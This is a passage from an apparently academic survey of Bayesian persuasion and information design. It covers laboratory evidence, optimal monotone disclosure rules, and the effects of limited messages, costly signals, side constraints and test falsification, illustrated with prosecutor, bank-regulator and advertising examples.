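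A quantal response model fitted to the full-commitment treatments reproduces between 70 and 80 percent of the gap. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model's list of possible strategies is taken from the same data, separately for each treatment. The evidence from senders who acted in both stages is more persuasive, but it does not establish the cause. These senders may not have understood commitment, may have expected receivers to ignore it, or may have copied in the first stage what they planned to do in the second.

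The difficulty of the task does not seem to fully explain these results. In their supplement (2022), Fréchette and colleagues report an easier version with full commitment, false messages allowed and no empty message. Informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.41, still short of 0.5. In another version, they raised the receiver's threshold from 1/2 to 3/4 without making the sender's task any harder. Senders revealed more, but the increase was only about a third of what the model predicts.

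### One threshold or many

In the version with two messages, receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the correct posterior was above one half and 11 percent of the time when it was below. They also reacted to the colour of the message itself. When the posterior was at least one half, they guessed red after 62 percent of "red" messages but 38 percent of "blue" ones.

On average this looks like quantal response, but the supplement shows that much of the smoothness comes from differences between people. Almost nine in ten receivers made more than 80 percent of their guesses as if they had a personal threshold. Some needed much more evidence than a Bayesian, some much less, and only about a quarter came within five percentage points of the Bayesian benchmark. A sender who meets a new receiver each time does not need to know whether her choices are erratic or follow an unusual threshold,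 and Feng and colleagues note that a quantal-response receiver is mathematically equivalent to a large audience of rational receivers with different preferences. The difference matters to a prosecutor who appears before the same judge for years, because he can learn her threshold if she has one.

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, took the sender's role themselves and recruited 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as receivers. In each of 20 questions, the computer picked urn X or urn Y with known probabilities and drew a ball from it, and the worker, who knew what both urns contained, guessed the urn. The prior probability of X was 0.4 for one group of workers and 0.2 for the other. Tang and Ho chose the urns' contents so that a red ball implied the same set of posteriors in both groups, ranging from 0.2 to 0.9.

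The workers behaved differently in the two groups, which Bayesian workers would not have done. The share who chose X rose gradually with the posterior instead of jumping at 0.5. In the group with the higher prior, the best signal for a sender who wanted workers to choose X produced a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7. This agrees with the middle rows of the quantal response table. A model with quantal response and distorted beliefs predicted the workers' choices with less than half the squared error of the Bayesian model. The gradual rise alone does not show that individual workers chose at random, since workers with different personal thresholds would produce the same pattern.

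### Simpler tasks

Senders do better when the experimenter makes the task easier. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) gave senders two red and three blue cards to place in red or blue envelopes. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes, the computer picked one, and the receiver guessed the colour of the card inside. In the pilot, senders had six strategies and seemed to choose among them at random. Nguyen then cut the list to four, extended the game to 80 paid rounds and showed the average past payoff of each strategy. By the end, about 70 percent of senders chose the best strategy, and receivers behaved as predicted in 91 percent of rounds. Nguyen made these changes together, so the comparison does not show which of them helped.

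The best strategy in that game differs from the textbook one, which leaves the receiver indifferent when she sees a red envelope. The textbook sender puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes. He wins four times in five if the receiver always guesses red when she sees a red envelope, but less than three times in five if she does so less than 75 percent of the time. If he puts only one blue card in a red envelope, she has a clear reason to guess red, and he wins three times in five. Most of Nguyen's senders learned to give receivers a clear reason to guess red.

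Fréchette and colleagues describe two other experiments that simplified the task further. Au and Li (2018) let senders choose the posteriors directly, so receivers did not have to apply Bayes' rule, and added a concern for reciprocity to the model. They found some inconsistencies with the standard theory. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019) built parts of the equilibrium into the task and compared persuasion by information with persuasion by payment. Their senders came close to the theory on average and kept more of the surplus when they used information than when they used payment. Neither experiment tests whether people can do the steps it removes. *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) tests a harder problem in the laboratory, information design with several receivers.

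### From students to judges

Receivers in these experiments have advantages that a judge lacks. The screen shows them the sender's rule in numbers, a computer enforces the commitment, and in Fréchette and colleagues' design subjects learn the truth after every round. A judge has to guess how the prosecutor designed his investigation and may never learn whether she was right. The experiments can show whether people use such information well when they have it, but not whether they would have it outside the laboratory.

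A judge has training and time, hears from a defence lawyer, and has far more at stake than the people Tang and Ho paid three cents for a correct guess. But training does not seem to eliminate these mistakes, since de Clippel and Zhang cite several studies that found judges make errors in statistical reasoning, including base-rate neglect. Those studies make it reasonable to expect biased updating in court, but they do not measure how judges respond to a prosecutor who designs his evidence around the bias.

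Thresholds are also harder to interpret outside the laboratory. When an experimenter pays the same for both kinds of correct guess, a participant who needs a probability of 0.7 before guessing one of the states is making a mistake. A judge who needs 0.7 before convicting may instead think that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. With two verdicts and two states, the prosecutor can persuade both kinds of judge in the same way, but a reformer who wants to help judges decide better needs to know whether the threshold is a mistake.

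Receivers' trust also matters for verifiable disclosure. The prosecutor's conviction rate of 0.3 in that case assumes that the judge takes silence as proof of innocence. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that in experiments with one relevant attribute, senders often withhold bad news and receivers stay too optimistic about what they have not seen. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies of food labels and restaurant hygiene grades that suggest professional senders also withhold bad news. A prosecutor facing such a trusting judge could win more than 30 percent of his cases without commitment.

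## When a simple disclosure rule is already optimal

The prosecutor's best signal labels a random 3/7 of innocent defendants "guilty", which makes it hard to audit. Other optimal signals need no randomness but follow implausible rules, such as giving the weakest banks the same score as the strongest. In *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024), Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk doubt that a bank regulator could credibly use either kind of signal. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues point out in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (2023) that a bank might sue if a riskier one got a better rating. Such ratings might also encourage banks to take unnecessary risks.

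A rule avoids both problems if it is deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same message, and monotone, meaning that a higher state never leads to a lower message. Such a rule divides the range of states into intervals and, for each interval, reveals either the exact state or only the interval. In some problems, a rule of this kind is optimal for the sender.

### What a ban on randomisation costs

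A ban on randomisation halves the prosecutor's conviction rate, from 60 to 30 percent. He loses this much because he needs to split the 700 innocent defendants, and the evidence puts them all in a single group. If the evidence divided them into three equal groups, he could report one group as "guilty" and convict 53 percent of all defendants. With seven equal groups, he could report three as "guilty" and convict the full 60 percent.

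The prosecutor could even create groups artificially. Suppose the laboratory reports an innocent defendant as "guilty" whenever the case number ends in 0, 1, 2 or 3. The conviction rate is then about 58 percent, and an auditor can check every report. But the judge must not see the case numbers. If she did, she would acquit everyone whose number ended in one of those four digits, because the laboratory reports all of them as "guilty" whether or not they are. She would convict only the guilty defendants with other numbers, who make up 18 percent of all defendants.

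A deterministic rule can still be indefensible. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk give an abstract example that also works in a courtroom. Suppose the best available test puts the probability of guilt at 1 for 300 defendants, 0.01 for 400 and 0 for 300. Under the best deterministic rule for the prosecutor, he reports the 300 guilty defendants and the 300 certainly innocent ones as "guilty" and clears the 400 slightly suspicious ones. The judge convicts 600. If the rule must also be monotone, the prosecutor has to include the 400 before he can include anyone less suspicious. Including them would lower the average probability of guilt to 0.43, which is too low to convict, so he does best with full disclosure and wins 300 convictions.

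### When only the expected state matters

When there are many possible states, the theory is most complete for problems where payoffs depend only on the receiver's expectation of the state. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, list clinical trials, bank stress tests, school grades and quality certificates among the applications.

Suppose a bank's strength is uniform between 0 and 1, and an investor funds it if she expects its strength to be at least 0.6. A regulator wants as many banks as possible to get funding. If he says nothing, she expects 0.5 and funds none. If he reveals each bank's strength, she funds 40 percent. But if he passes every bank above 0.2 and fails the rest, the average strength of those that pass is 0.6, and she funds 80 percent. This rule is deterministic and monotone, and no other signal does better. A cautious regulator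 can raise the pass mark to 0.22, which would persuade even an investor who required 0.61, and 78 percent of banks would still get funding.

Concavification overstates the share of banks that can be funded if its only constraint is that the investor's expectations average to 0.5. She could then expect a strength of 0 from one sixth of banks and 0.6 from the rest, and fund 83 percent. No disclosure rule can produce those expectations, because she can expect a strength of 0 only if she is certain that the bank has none, and almost no banks are that weak.

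The missing constraint comes from the fact that pooling replaces several states with their average. Posterior means are therefore less spread out than the states themselves. Economists call any distribution that pooling could produce a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. It has to meet two conditions:

- The posterior means average to the prior mean.
- For every number x, the average amount by which the posterior mean falls short of x is no larger than the average amount by which the state falls short of x. (The shortfall counts as zero when there is none.)

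Conversely, for every distribution that meets both conditions, there is a signal that produces it. The 83 percent plan fails the second condition. At x = 0.2, the posterior means would fall short of x by 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.033 on average, but the states fall short by only 0.02. The second condition never binds for the prosecutor because his two states are already as spread out as possible, so concavification gives him an exact answer.

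Kamenica and Gentzkow use an example with three states, −1, 0 and 1, to show that concavifying over the mean gives only an upper bound on the sender's payoff. The receiver's action equals her expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff is the square of her action. Concavifying over the mean gives a payoff of 1 for every prior. But the sender gets 1 when the receiver is sure the state is −1 or sure it is 1, and 0 when she is sure it is 0, so he can reach an expected payoff of 1 only if the state is never 0. If the three states are equally likely, his best expected payoff is 2/3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that concavifying over the mean can still be used to determine whether the sender can gain from persuasion at all.

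### Proving that a rule is optimal

To show that no signal beats the regulator's pass mark, we can use a method from Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*. They treat the sender as a consumer who buys posterior beliefs at market prices. As Arieli and colleagues restate the result, a signal is optimal if there is a price function p with four properties:

1. p(x) is at least as high as the sender's payoff at every posterior mean x.
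2. p is convex.
3. p equals the sender's payoff at every posterior mean that the signal produces.
4. The average of p over these posterior means equals its average over the states.

The first two properties limit the sender's average payoff under any signal. It is at most the average of p over the posterior means, which is at most the average of p over the states, because replacing several states by their mean cannot raise the average of a convex function. The other two properties mean that the signal in question reaches this limit.

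For the regulator, let p(x) be 0 up to 0.2 and (x − 0.2)/0.4 above it. This function is convex and never below his payoff, which is 0 for means under 0.6 and 1 from there on. The two are equal at every mean up to 0.2 and at 0.6, the average strength of the banks that pass. Over the 80 percent of banks above 0.2, p averages 1, so its average over all banks is 0.8. No signal can give the regulator an average payoff above 0.8, and the pass mark gives him exactly 0.8.

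The price of a state is how much that state adds to the sender's total. A bank of strength 1 has a price of 2 because it can secure funding for itself and for a bank of strength 0.2. In the courtroom, a guilty defendant has a price of 2 and an innocent one a price of 0, because each guilty defendant allows the prosecutor to convict one innocent defendant as well. The 300 guilty defendants therefore account for 600 convictions.

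Dworczak and Martini show that such prices exist for most payoff functions that depend on the mean of a single number. In *The persuasion duality*, Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024) extend this result to general states and beliefs, provided that a small change in the receiver's belief never causes a disproportionately large change in the sender's payoff. They also show how to construct the prices when payoffs depend smoothly on one or more averages. The analyst guesses which posterior means the best signal produces, draws the tangent to the payoff graph at each of them, and uses the height of the highest tangent at each state as that state's price. If these prices pass a version of the test above, the guess was right. The analyst still has to supply the guess, so it helps to know when a simple rule is likely to work.

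### Revealing one side of a cut-off

Upper censorship is a disclosure rule that reveals only the states below a cut-off. For the expected-state case, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that it is optimal for every continuous prior if and only if the sender's payoff is S-shaped in the posterior mean, meaning convex up to some point and concave after it. The regulator's payoff, a single step, is a limiting case of an S-shaped payoff.

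Let V be the sender's payoff, c the cut-off and m the average of the states above it. Unless the sender does best by revealing or pooling everything, the best cut-off satisfies

V(m) + V′(m) × (c − m) = V(c)

The left side is the height, at c, of the line tangent to the payoff graph at m. If the sender raises the cut-off slightly, the states just above the old cut-off leave the pool, and his payoff from them drops from V(m) to V(c). The average of the remaining pool also rises, which increases his payoff from every state in it. At the best cut-off, this loss and gain cancel.

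In the earlier example of a seller whose buyers' thresholds have a triangular density, the best cut-off was about 0.23. The pool has an average quality of 0.61, and at that quality he sells to 70 percent of buyers. The tangent to the payoff graph at 0.61 falls to 0.10 at the cut-off, which equals the share of buyers he sells to when he reveals a quality of 0.23. The price function for this rule follows the payoff graph up to the cut-off and the tangent after it.

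When receivers choose between two actions and have private thresholds for acting, a sender who only wants them to act has an S-shaped payoff exactly when the density of thresholds has a single peak. If he also puts some weight on their welfare, positive or negative, his payoff is S-shaped for every possible weight exactly when the density is log-concave. The sender doesn't need to know the prior to check either condition, though he needs it to find the cut-off. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also show that, when the density is log-concave, the sender should move the cut-off to reveal less if receivers become more willing to act or if he cares less about their welfare.

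An even simpler approach is to reveal either everything or nothing, but one of these two rules is always optimal only if the density is exponential. With any other density, another rule is better than both for some combination of prior and welfare weight.

These results assume a continuous state. With finitely many states, the best signal may have to randomise at the cut-off, as the prosecutor does with innocent defendants. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk prove that, for an S-shaped payoff, the best deterministic monotone rule keeps the same cut-off state, so the sender only has to compare revealing that state with pooling it. If his payoff rises with the posterior mean from 0 to at most 1, he loses no more than the probability of the cut-off state by not randomising, because he could reveal that state and raise the mean of those still pooled. This bound is large when 70 percent of defendants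 share a state and small when a test has a hundred possible scores.

### Several intervals

When the payoff isn't S-shaped, the sender may still do best with a rule that uses several intervals. For a continuous state, Dworczak and Martini give a condition that guarantees an interval rule is optimal. It holds whenever no part of the payoff graph is concave, then convex, then concave again. Arieli and colleagues note that the condition is also necessary for interval rules to be optimal for every prior. Dworczak and Kolotilin's related condition for smooth payoffs is that no straight line is tangent to the graph at two points while the graph stays on or below the line between them, which is easy to check with a ruler.

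For two actions, another result allows the sender's payoff to depend on the state. Mensch (2021), in *Monotone persuasion*, assumes that higher states make the higher action more attractive to the receiver, and proves that a monotone partition is optimal if higher states also make that action more attractive to the sender. This condition holds for the school that gains more from placing strong students, but it fails for the used-car seller who would rather keep his good cars.

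In an example adapted from Arieli and colleagues, the payoff graph has two steps. Bank strength is again uniform between 0 and 1. The investor now provides full funding if she expects a strength of at least 2/3, half funding if she expects at least 1/3 but less than 2/3, and nothing otherwise. The regulator wants to maximise average funding.

| Rule | Deterministic | Monotone | Average funding |
|---|---|---|---|
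| Reveal each bank's strength | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| Pass banks above 1/3 and fail the rest | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| "Fair" between 1/12 and 7/12, "good" for all others | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| "Good" for banks above 2/3 and a random quarter of the rest, "fair" for all others | No | Yes | 0.75 |

The last two rules each label half the banks "fair", with an average strength of 1/3, and half "good", with an average of 2/3. The price function p(x) = 1.5x proves that both rules are optimal, since it is never below the regulator's payoff and its average is 0.75, which is what both rules earn. It also touches the payoff graph at 1/3 and 2/3, as the ruler test requires. No rule that is both deterministic and monotone earns more than 2/3. The regulator can therefore require a deterministic rule or a monotone rule without lowering his payoff, but requiring both lowers it by a ninth.

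Neither optimal rule is attractive. One gives the weakest twelfth of banks a "good" score, so a bank of strength 0.1 would gain by becoming weaker. The other needs a lottery that nobody can audit.

Failing the ruler test does not always rule out a simple optimum. If bank strength were uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, the banks would be too similar for the regulator to produce posterior means as far apart as 1/3 and 2/3. His best rule would then be a single cut-off at 0.58, with full funding above it and half funding below.

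Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk find the best deterministic monotone rule for a continuous state and a smooth payoff that is concave, then convex, then concave. The rule reveals the states in the middle and pools those at each end. If every unrestricted optimum is non-monotone, the best monotone rule is either a single cut-off or no disclosure. They apply this to a government that can close news outlets. Each outlet endorses the government if the government's quality is above the outlet's standard. Closing outlets can only merge neighbouring levels of quality, so every rule available to the government is deterministic and monotone. If the distribution of citizens' thresholds has one peak, the government permits the most supportive outlets and closes the rest. In a polarised society, it either closes all outlets or permits a single moderate one.

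### What remains when intervals fail

Even when no interval rule is optimal, the expected-state case has limited complexity. Arieli and colleagues prove that some optimal signal always has a form they call bi-pooling. It divides a continuous range of states into intervals and does one of three things in each:

- It reveals the exact state.
- It pools the whole interval into one message.
- It uses two messages for the interval, with different posterior means.

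The two-step funding example uses the third option for all banks at once. Within such an interval, the sender can always use either kind of rule in the table: a deterministic rule that sends one message in a middle section and the other on both sides of it, or a random rule under which higher states are more likely to get the better message. A sender with a continuous state therefore never needs randomness if he can keep a complicated rule secret from the banks or defend it in court.

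A pooled interval needs at most two messages. If it had three posterior means and the contraction constraint left some slack, the sender could move a little probability from the middle mean to the outer two, or the reverse, without changing the average. His payoff is linear in these probabilities, so at least one direction does not hurt him, and he can continue in that direction until he reaches a simpler distribution. Arieli and colleagues also prove that every bi-pooling distribution is the only optimum for some payoff function, so no smaller class of signals would be enough for all problems.

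Dworczak and Kolotilin find a weaker version for states with several dimensions, such as a bank's capital and liquidity. Some optimal signal divides the states into convex regions, and within each region, no posterior mean is an average of others. With one dimension, a region can have at most two posterior means, but with two dimensions it can have infinitely many, so the result gives much less guidance to a regulator who needs to publish a rule.

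### Rules that pair states

Interval rules depend heavily on the assumption that only the expected state matters. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2025) replaces this assumption with more general preferences. The receiver chooses an action on a continuous scale and has a single best action at every belief. The sender always prefers higher actions, while the receiver prefers higher actions in higher states. The paper proves that some optimal signal pools at most two states in each message. Under a further condition on the payoffs, every optimal signal has this form, so pooling a whole interval is never optimal.

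An example in which the sender's payoff depends on the state shows why. A platform shows a user one of four equally likely adverts, worth 1, 2, 3 and 6 to her. The platform earns 12, 6, 4 and 2 per click, respectively. The user's chance of clicking is 10 percent for each unit of value she expects.

| What the platform reveals | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| The value of each advert | 1.20 |
| Whether the value is above or below 2.5 | 1.35 |
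| Nothing | 1.80 |
| Whether the advert is in the pair {1, 6} or the pair {2, 3} | 1.85 |

The platform wants to attract clicks to the profitable adverts, which are the ones users value least, so it pools them with adverts users value more. Pooling everything does this, but the pairs do slightly better. On average, users value the pair {1, 6} more than {2, 3} and so click on it more often, and the platform also earns more per click.

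Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky call the pattern in the last row single-dipped disclosure, because the more extreme pair leads to the higher action. In other problems the more moderate pair leads to the higher action, and they give conditions for each case. They also describe negative assortative disclosure, which pairs the highest state with the lowest and continues inwards until one state in the middle remains. The pattern is similar in Goldstein and Leitner's stress tests, where the regulator pools the weakest banks it wants to save with the strongest banks, and these two groups receive the most funding.

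Pairing simplifies the mathematics, but it is not simple in practice, because with a continuous state it can require a different message for every pair. It also violates monotonicity, since an advertiser whose product is worth 2 would get more clicks if the product were worth 1. *Assortative Information Disclosure*, an earlier version of the paper, argues that interval pooling is optimal because of the "non-genericity" of linear utilities, but adds that a non-generic assumption can still be important.

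Interval rules are more robust than this suggests. If the sender's true payoffs differ from those in an expected-state model by at most δ, and the receiver behaves as the model predicts, then the sender's average payoff from any signal changes by at most δ. The rule that is optimal in the model is therefore within 2δ of the true optimum. In the advert example, the platform loses less than 3 percent of its earnings if it says nothing instead of using the pairs.

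### Checking the conditions in practice

The expected-state assumption is mild when the receiver has two actions and the sender cares only about which one she takes. We can then define the state as the receiver's payoff gain from acting, and she acts when her expected gain is at least zero. The assumption becomes restrictive when the sender prefers some states to others, as the platform does, or when the receiver chooses among many actions and cares about risk as well as the average.

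The S-shape is harder to verify, because it concerns thresholds that nobody observes directly. A regulator could estimate them from how often investors funded banks with different published scores. To justify upper censorship, he only needs to show that the density has one peak, which takes less data than estimating its exact shape. Log-concavity also restricts how quickly the density falls in the tails, where he will have the fewest observations. If investors fall into two groups, such as cautious pension funds and aggressive hedge funds, he should suspect two peaks and compare several cut-offs instead of relying on the theorem.

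He can also judge a simple rule without checking any of these shape conditions. Any convex function that is never below his payoff gives an upper limit on what the best signal could achieve, even if it isn't the right price function. In the two-step funding example, the line 1.5x limits average funding to 1.5 times the banks' average strength, however strength is distributed around that average. If the average strength is 0.5, the limit is 0.75, so when a single pass mark achieves 0.67, a more elaborate rule could add at most 0.08.

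## What is lost when the choice of signal is restricted

A regulator who publishes a single pass mark can switch to a finer rule if the pass mark lowers his payoff too much, but many senders cannot change the limits on their signals. A loan officer has to fit every borrower into the bank's rating scale, and a prosecutor can use only the forensic tests that exist. Such limits usually lower the sender's payoff, but only some of them leave the receiver better informed.

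### Too few messages

Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a sender who can use at most k messages. The limit does not lower his payoff if k is at least the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. The prosecutor never needs a third message, because there are only two verdicts. The limit matters when there are many states and the sender wants to steer the receiver towards several actions.

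Every point on the concave curve from the first section is an average of points on the sender's payoff graph. Each of those points needs its own message, so a sender with k messages can average at most k points. Aybas and Turkel call the best payoff he can reach with k messages the k-concavification. One can find it by concavifying the payoff graph along each slice through the prior (a line for two messages, a plane for three) and choosing the slice that gives him the highest payoff.

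Suppose a consultant earns 1 if his client launches any of three products and 0 otherwise. Each product suits a different one of three equally likely market conditions, A, B and C. The client launches a product only if she thinks the probability of its condition is at least 0.8. With three messages, the consultant can reveal the condition and always earn 1.

With two messages, only one can lead her to launch a product. If both did, two of the markets would need a combined prior probability of at least 0.8, but theirs is only 2/3. The consultant therefore picks one product, say A, and recommends it whenever the market is A and in one eighth of the other cases. The recommendation has probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/8 = 5/12 and is right 80 percent of the time. This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 0.8. The best slice is the line from certainty of A to an even split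 between B and C.

The third message raises the consultant's payoff from 5/12 to 1, a gain of 140 percent. Aybas and Turkel prove that, if the sender's lowest possible payoff is set to zero, one more message can add at most

2/(k − 1) × the best payoff with k messages

Allowing k + 1 messages instead of k raises the sender's best payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1), which is 200 percent for k = 2. The bound holds because the sender can take the best signal with k + 1 messages and merge the two that contribute least to his payoff. Those two contribute at most a share 2/(k + 1) of the total, so he keeps at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of it. No smaller bound is possible. For example, with four markets of probability 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the sender earns 1/3 with two messages and 1 with three.

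The bound on the gain from an extra message shrinks quickly. A sender with five messages can gain at most 50 percent from a sixth, and Aybas and Turkel cite a 1998 survey in which the fifty largest US banks used a median of five grades for loans in good standing. The actual gains need not shrink steadily. In one of their examples, each message from the third to the seventh adds 1/8 to the sender's payoff and the eighth adds 1/4, because he no longer needs a message that tells the receiver to do nothing. With fewer than eight messages, he should use them for the most likely states.

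Limiting the consultant to two messages does not help the client. With two messages, she is indifferent between following the recommendation and ignoring it, so the recommendation is worth nothing to her. With three, the consultant is content with any signal that is right at least 80 percent of the time for each product, and the client gains if he chooses one that is right more often.

### When information is costly

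A sender may prefer a less accurate signal when information is costly. Concavification does not work for every kind of cost, because it requires the sender's payoff to depend only on the receiver's posterior, while the cost may depend on the whole signal. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) avoid this problem by assuming that the cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy or any other concave function of beliefs. The cost, like the sender's payoff, is then an average over posteriors, so the sender can subtract the cost of each posterior from his payoff at that posterior and concavify the difference.

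Suppose uncertainty at a belief μ is 2μ(1 − μ), which is 0.42 at the prior, and removing one unit of it costs the prosecutor c. He still wants a "guilty" report to raise the judge's belief to exactly 0.5. If an "innocent" report lowers it to x, his conviction rate is (0.3 − x)/(0.5 − x) and his cost is 0.4c(0.3 − x). The best x is zero if c is at most 2. If c is larger, he chooses x so that (0.5 − x)² = 1/(2c).

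| Price of information, c | Belief after "innocent" | Conviction rate | Cost | Prosecutor's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 12.5 or more | No investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the price rises to 2, the prosecutor pays more but runs the same investigation. Above 2, he saves money by running an investigation that no longer proves innocence. At 4.5, it clears a third of the guilty and reports 2/7 of the innocent as "guilty". The judge is right 70 percent of the time at every price in the table, so the cost neither helps nor hurts her.

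Gentzkow and Kamenica measure a signal's cost by the reduction in uncertainty from a fixed reference belief, which need not be the prior, because a drug trial, for example, should cost the same whatever people believed beforehand. If the prior differs from the reference belief, the sender can convert posteriors with the formula that Alonso and Câmara use for open disagreement. But some reasonable costs don't fit the assumption, such as a laboratory fee based on the sum of the laboratory's accuracy rates on guilty and innocent defendants.

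Higher costs can also help the receiver. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case with two separate questions, the second of which matters more to the receiver. When information is free, the sender answers the first question fully and says nothing about the second, but a small cost leads him to reveal something about the second.

### Side constraints

A sender may also have to meet a requirement such as a minimum standard of accuracy. *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) extends work by Le Treust and Tomala to any number of constraints that one can write as averages over posteriors. Each constraint acts like an extra state, so with N states and K constraints the sender needs at most N + K messages. Inequalities that do not bind do not count toward K.

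Suppose the court requires that at least a fifth of all defendants receive a report that puts the probability of guilt at 0.9 or more. There are two states and one constraint, so the prosecutor may need three messages. His best signal brings the judge's belief in guilt to 0.9 for 20 percent of defendants, to 0.5 for 24 percent and to 0 for the rest. The average belief is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.3, as Bayes plausibility requires, and the conviction rate is 0.44.

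Doval and Skreta show that the sender can weight the constraint by a multiplier, add it to his payoff and concavify as usual. Here the multiplier is 0.8, so a report that raises the belief in guilt to 0.9 is worth 1.8 to the prosecutor and one that raises it to 0.5 is worth 1. Both are worth 2 per unit of belief in guilt, so he is indifferent between them. Two messages would be enough to maximize the adjusted payoff, but only a mixture of the two "guilty" reports meets the requirement exactly, which is why he needs the extra message.

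If the court also limited the prosecutor to two messages, he would have to raise the judge's belief in guilt to 0.9 for every defendant she convicts, and his conviction rate would fall to 0.33. The judge would then be right 97 percent of the time instead of 86 percent. A limit on messages does not hurt the prosecutor on its own, but once he faces a side constraint, it lowers his conviction rate and makes the judge's verdicts more accurate.

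Some constraints don't require another message. In Doval and Skreta's courtroom example, the judge has time either to hear the prosecutor or to consult her own source, so the prosecutor must offer her at least the accuracy, U, that she could get without him. He still needs only two messages. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.3, his conviction rate is 1.3 − U, so each percentage point of accuracy he has to guarantee lowers it by one percentage point. If her own source is right 83 percent of the time, he convicts 47 percent of defendants instead of 60.

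### A fixed menu of tests

Ball and Espín-Sánchez (2021), in *Experimental Persuasion*, restrict the sender to a given set of tests. They compare a sender who must show the test result unaltered with one who can commit to garbling it, which means adding random errors before the receiver sees it.

Suppose the only test is positive for 90 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones. If the judge sees the raw result, she convicts 41 percent of defendants and is right 83 percent of the time. If the prosecutor can garble the result, he reports all positive results and about a quarter of negative ones as "guilty". The conviction rate rises to 55 percent, close to the 60 percent he could get with an unrestricted choice of signal, and the judge is right only 70 percent of the time. The calculation treats the test result as the state, as Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest. A negative result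 puts the probability of guilt at 0.05 and a positive one at 0.66, so the prosecutor concavifies between those two beliefs instead of between 0 and 1.

Giving the prosecutor more tests to choose from can harm the judge. Suppose he can also choose a second test, which is positive for 95 percent of the guilty and 40 percent of the innocent. A positive result on this test puts the probability of guilt just above one half. If he must show raw results, he chooses the second test, and the judge convicts 56.5 percent of defendants and is right 70.5 percent of the time. A court could raise her accuracy to 83 percent by refusing to admit that test, but this does not help if the prosecutor can garble the first test instead.

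The menu may also depend on what the receiver already believes. A court might permit a home search only when suspicion is strong enough. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023) allows for this by restricting the posteriors the sender can reach from each belief, which is more general than a fixed list of tests.

### Selecting from a sample

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) models a researcher who collects several observations and shows an evaluator only the highest ones. The evaluator knows how many he collected and accounts for the selection. Whether she would have preferred to be shown the same number chosen at random depends on the distribution of the noise.

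In one example, a forensic reading equals 1 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one, plus noise. The prosecutor shows the judge either one random reading or the higher of two.

| Noise | Reading shown | Conviction rate | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Random | 17% | 74.7% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Higher of two | 21% | 76.7% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Random | 56% | 74.2% |
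| Exponential, mean 1 | Higher of two | 21% | 70.9% |

With normal noise, selection helps both of them. Very high readings are rare under this distribution, and the higher of two readings varies less than a single one. The judge raises the reading she requires from 1.35 to 1.61 and separates the guilty from the innocent better than before. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail. It also never makes a reading too low, so a single reading below 1 proves innocence, and selection makes such proof rarer. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, with one reported observation, the evaluator always gains from more selection if the logarithm of −log F is concave, where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, and always loses if it is convex. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary case, in which selection makes no difference.

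An evaluator who doesn't know about the selection can also gain from it. If the judge in the second row mistook the reading for a random one and kept her old cut-off, the conviction rate would rise to 30 percent and she would be right 76 percent of the time. She was acquitting most guilty defendants before, so the extra convictions correct more errors than they add. Di Tillio and colleagues find such a gain when the evaluator strongly favours rejection to begin with. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory test in which researchers selected data as the theory predicts, but evaluators' responses differed significantly from the predicted ones.

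The prosecutor gains much less from selection than from the freedom to design tests. In Arieli and Stewart's model, a sender who can do both can often recover the full commitment payoff. In the normal case above, the prosecutor can only select, and he gets about a third of that payoff.

### Tests that someone can cheat

A test may also fail because the party being tested tampers with its inputs. Some car makers have fitted vehicles with software that lowers emissions only during official tests. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how a regulator should design a test when she expects such cheating. She commits to the test on behalf of whoever approves the cars, so here the designer and the receiver have the same interests.

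In the paper's numerical example, a car's margin below the legal emissions limit is uniformly distributed between −3 and 2, and the regulator's payoff from approving a car equals this margin. The manufacturer gets 1 from approval. He pays γ × d/(1 + d) to make a car look d units cleaner.

Suppose γ is 2. If the regulator approves every car that appears to meet the limit, all cars with a margin above −1 pass, because cheating costs their manufacturers less than 1. She does better by raising the pass mark to a margin of 1. Cheating is then not worthwhile for any manufacturer whose car violates the limit. Manufacturers of cars with margins between 0 and 1 do cheat, and their cars pass, which the regulator wants because those cars meet the limit. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test always relies on it.

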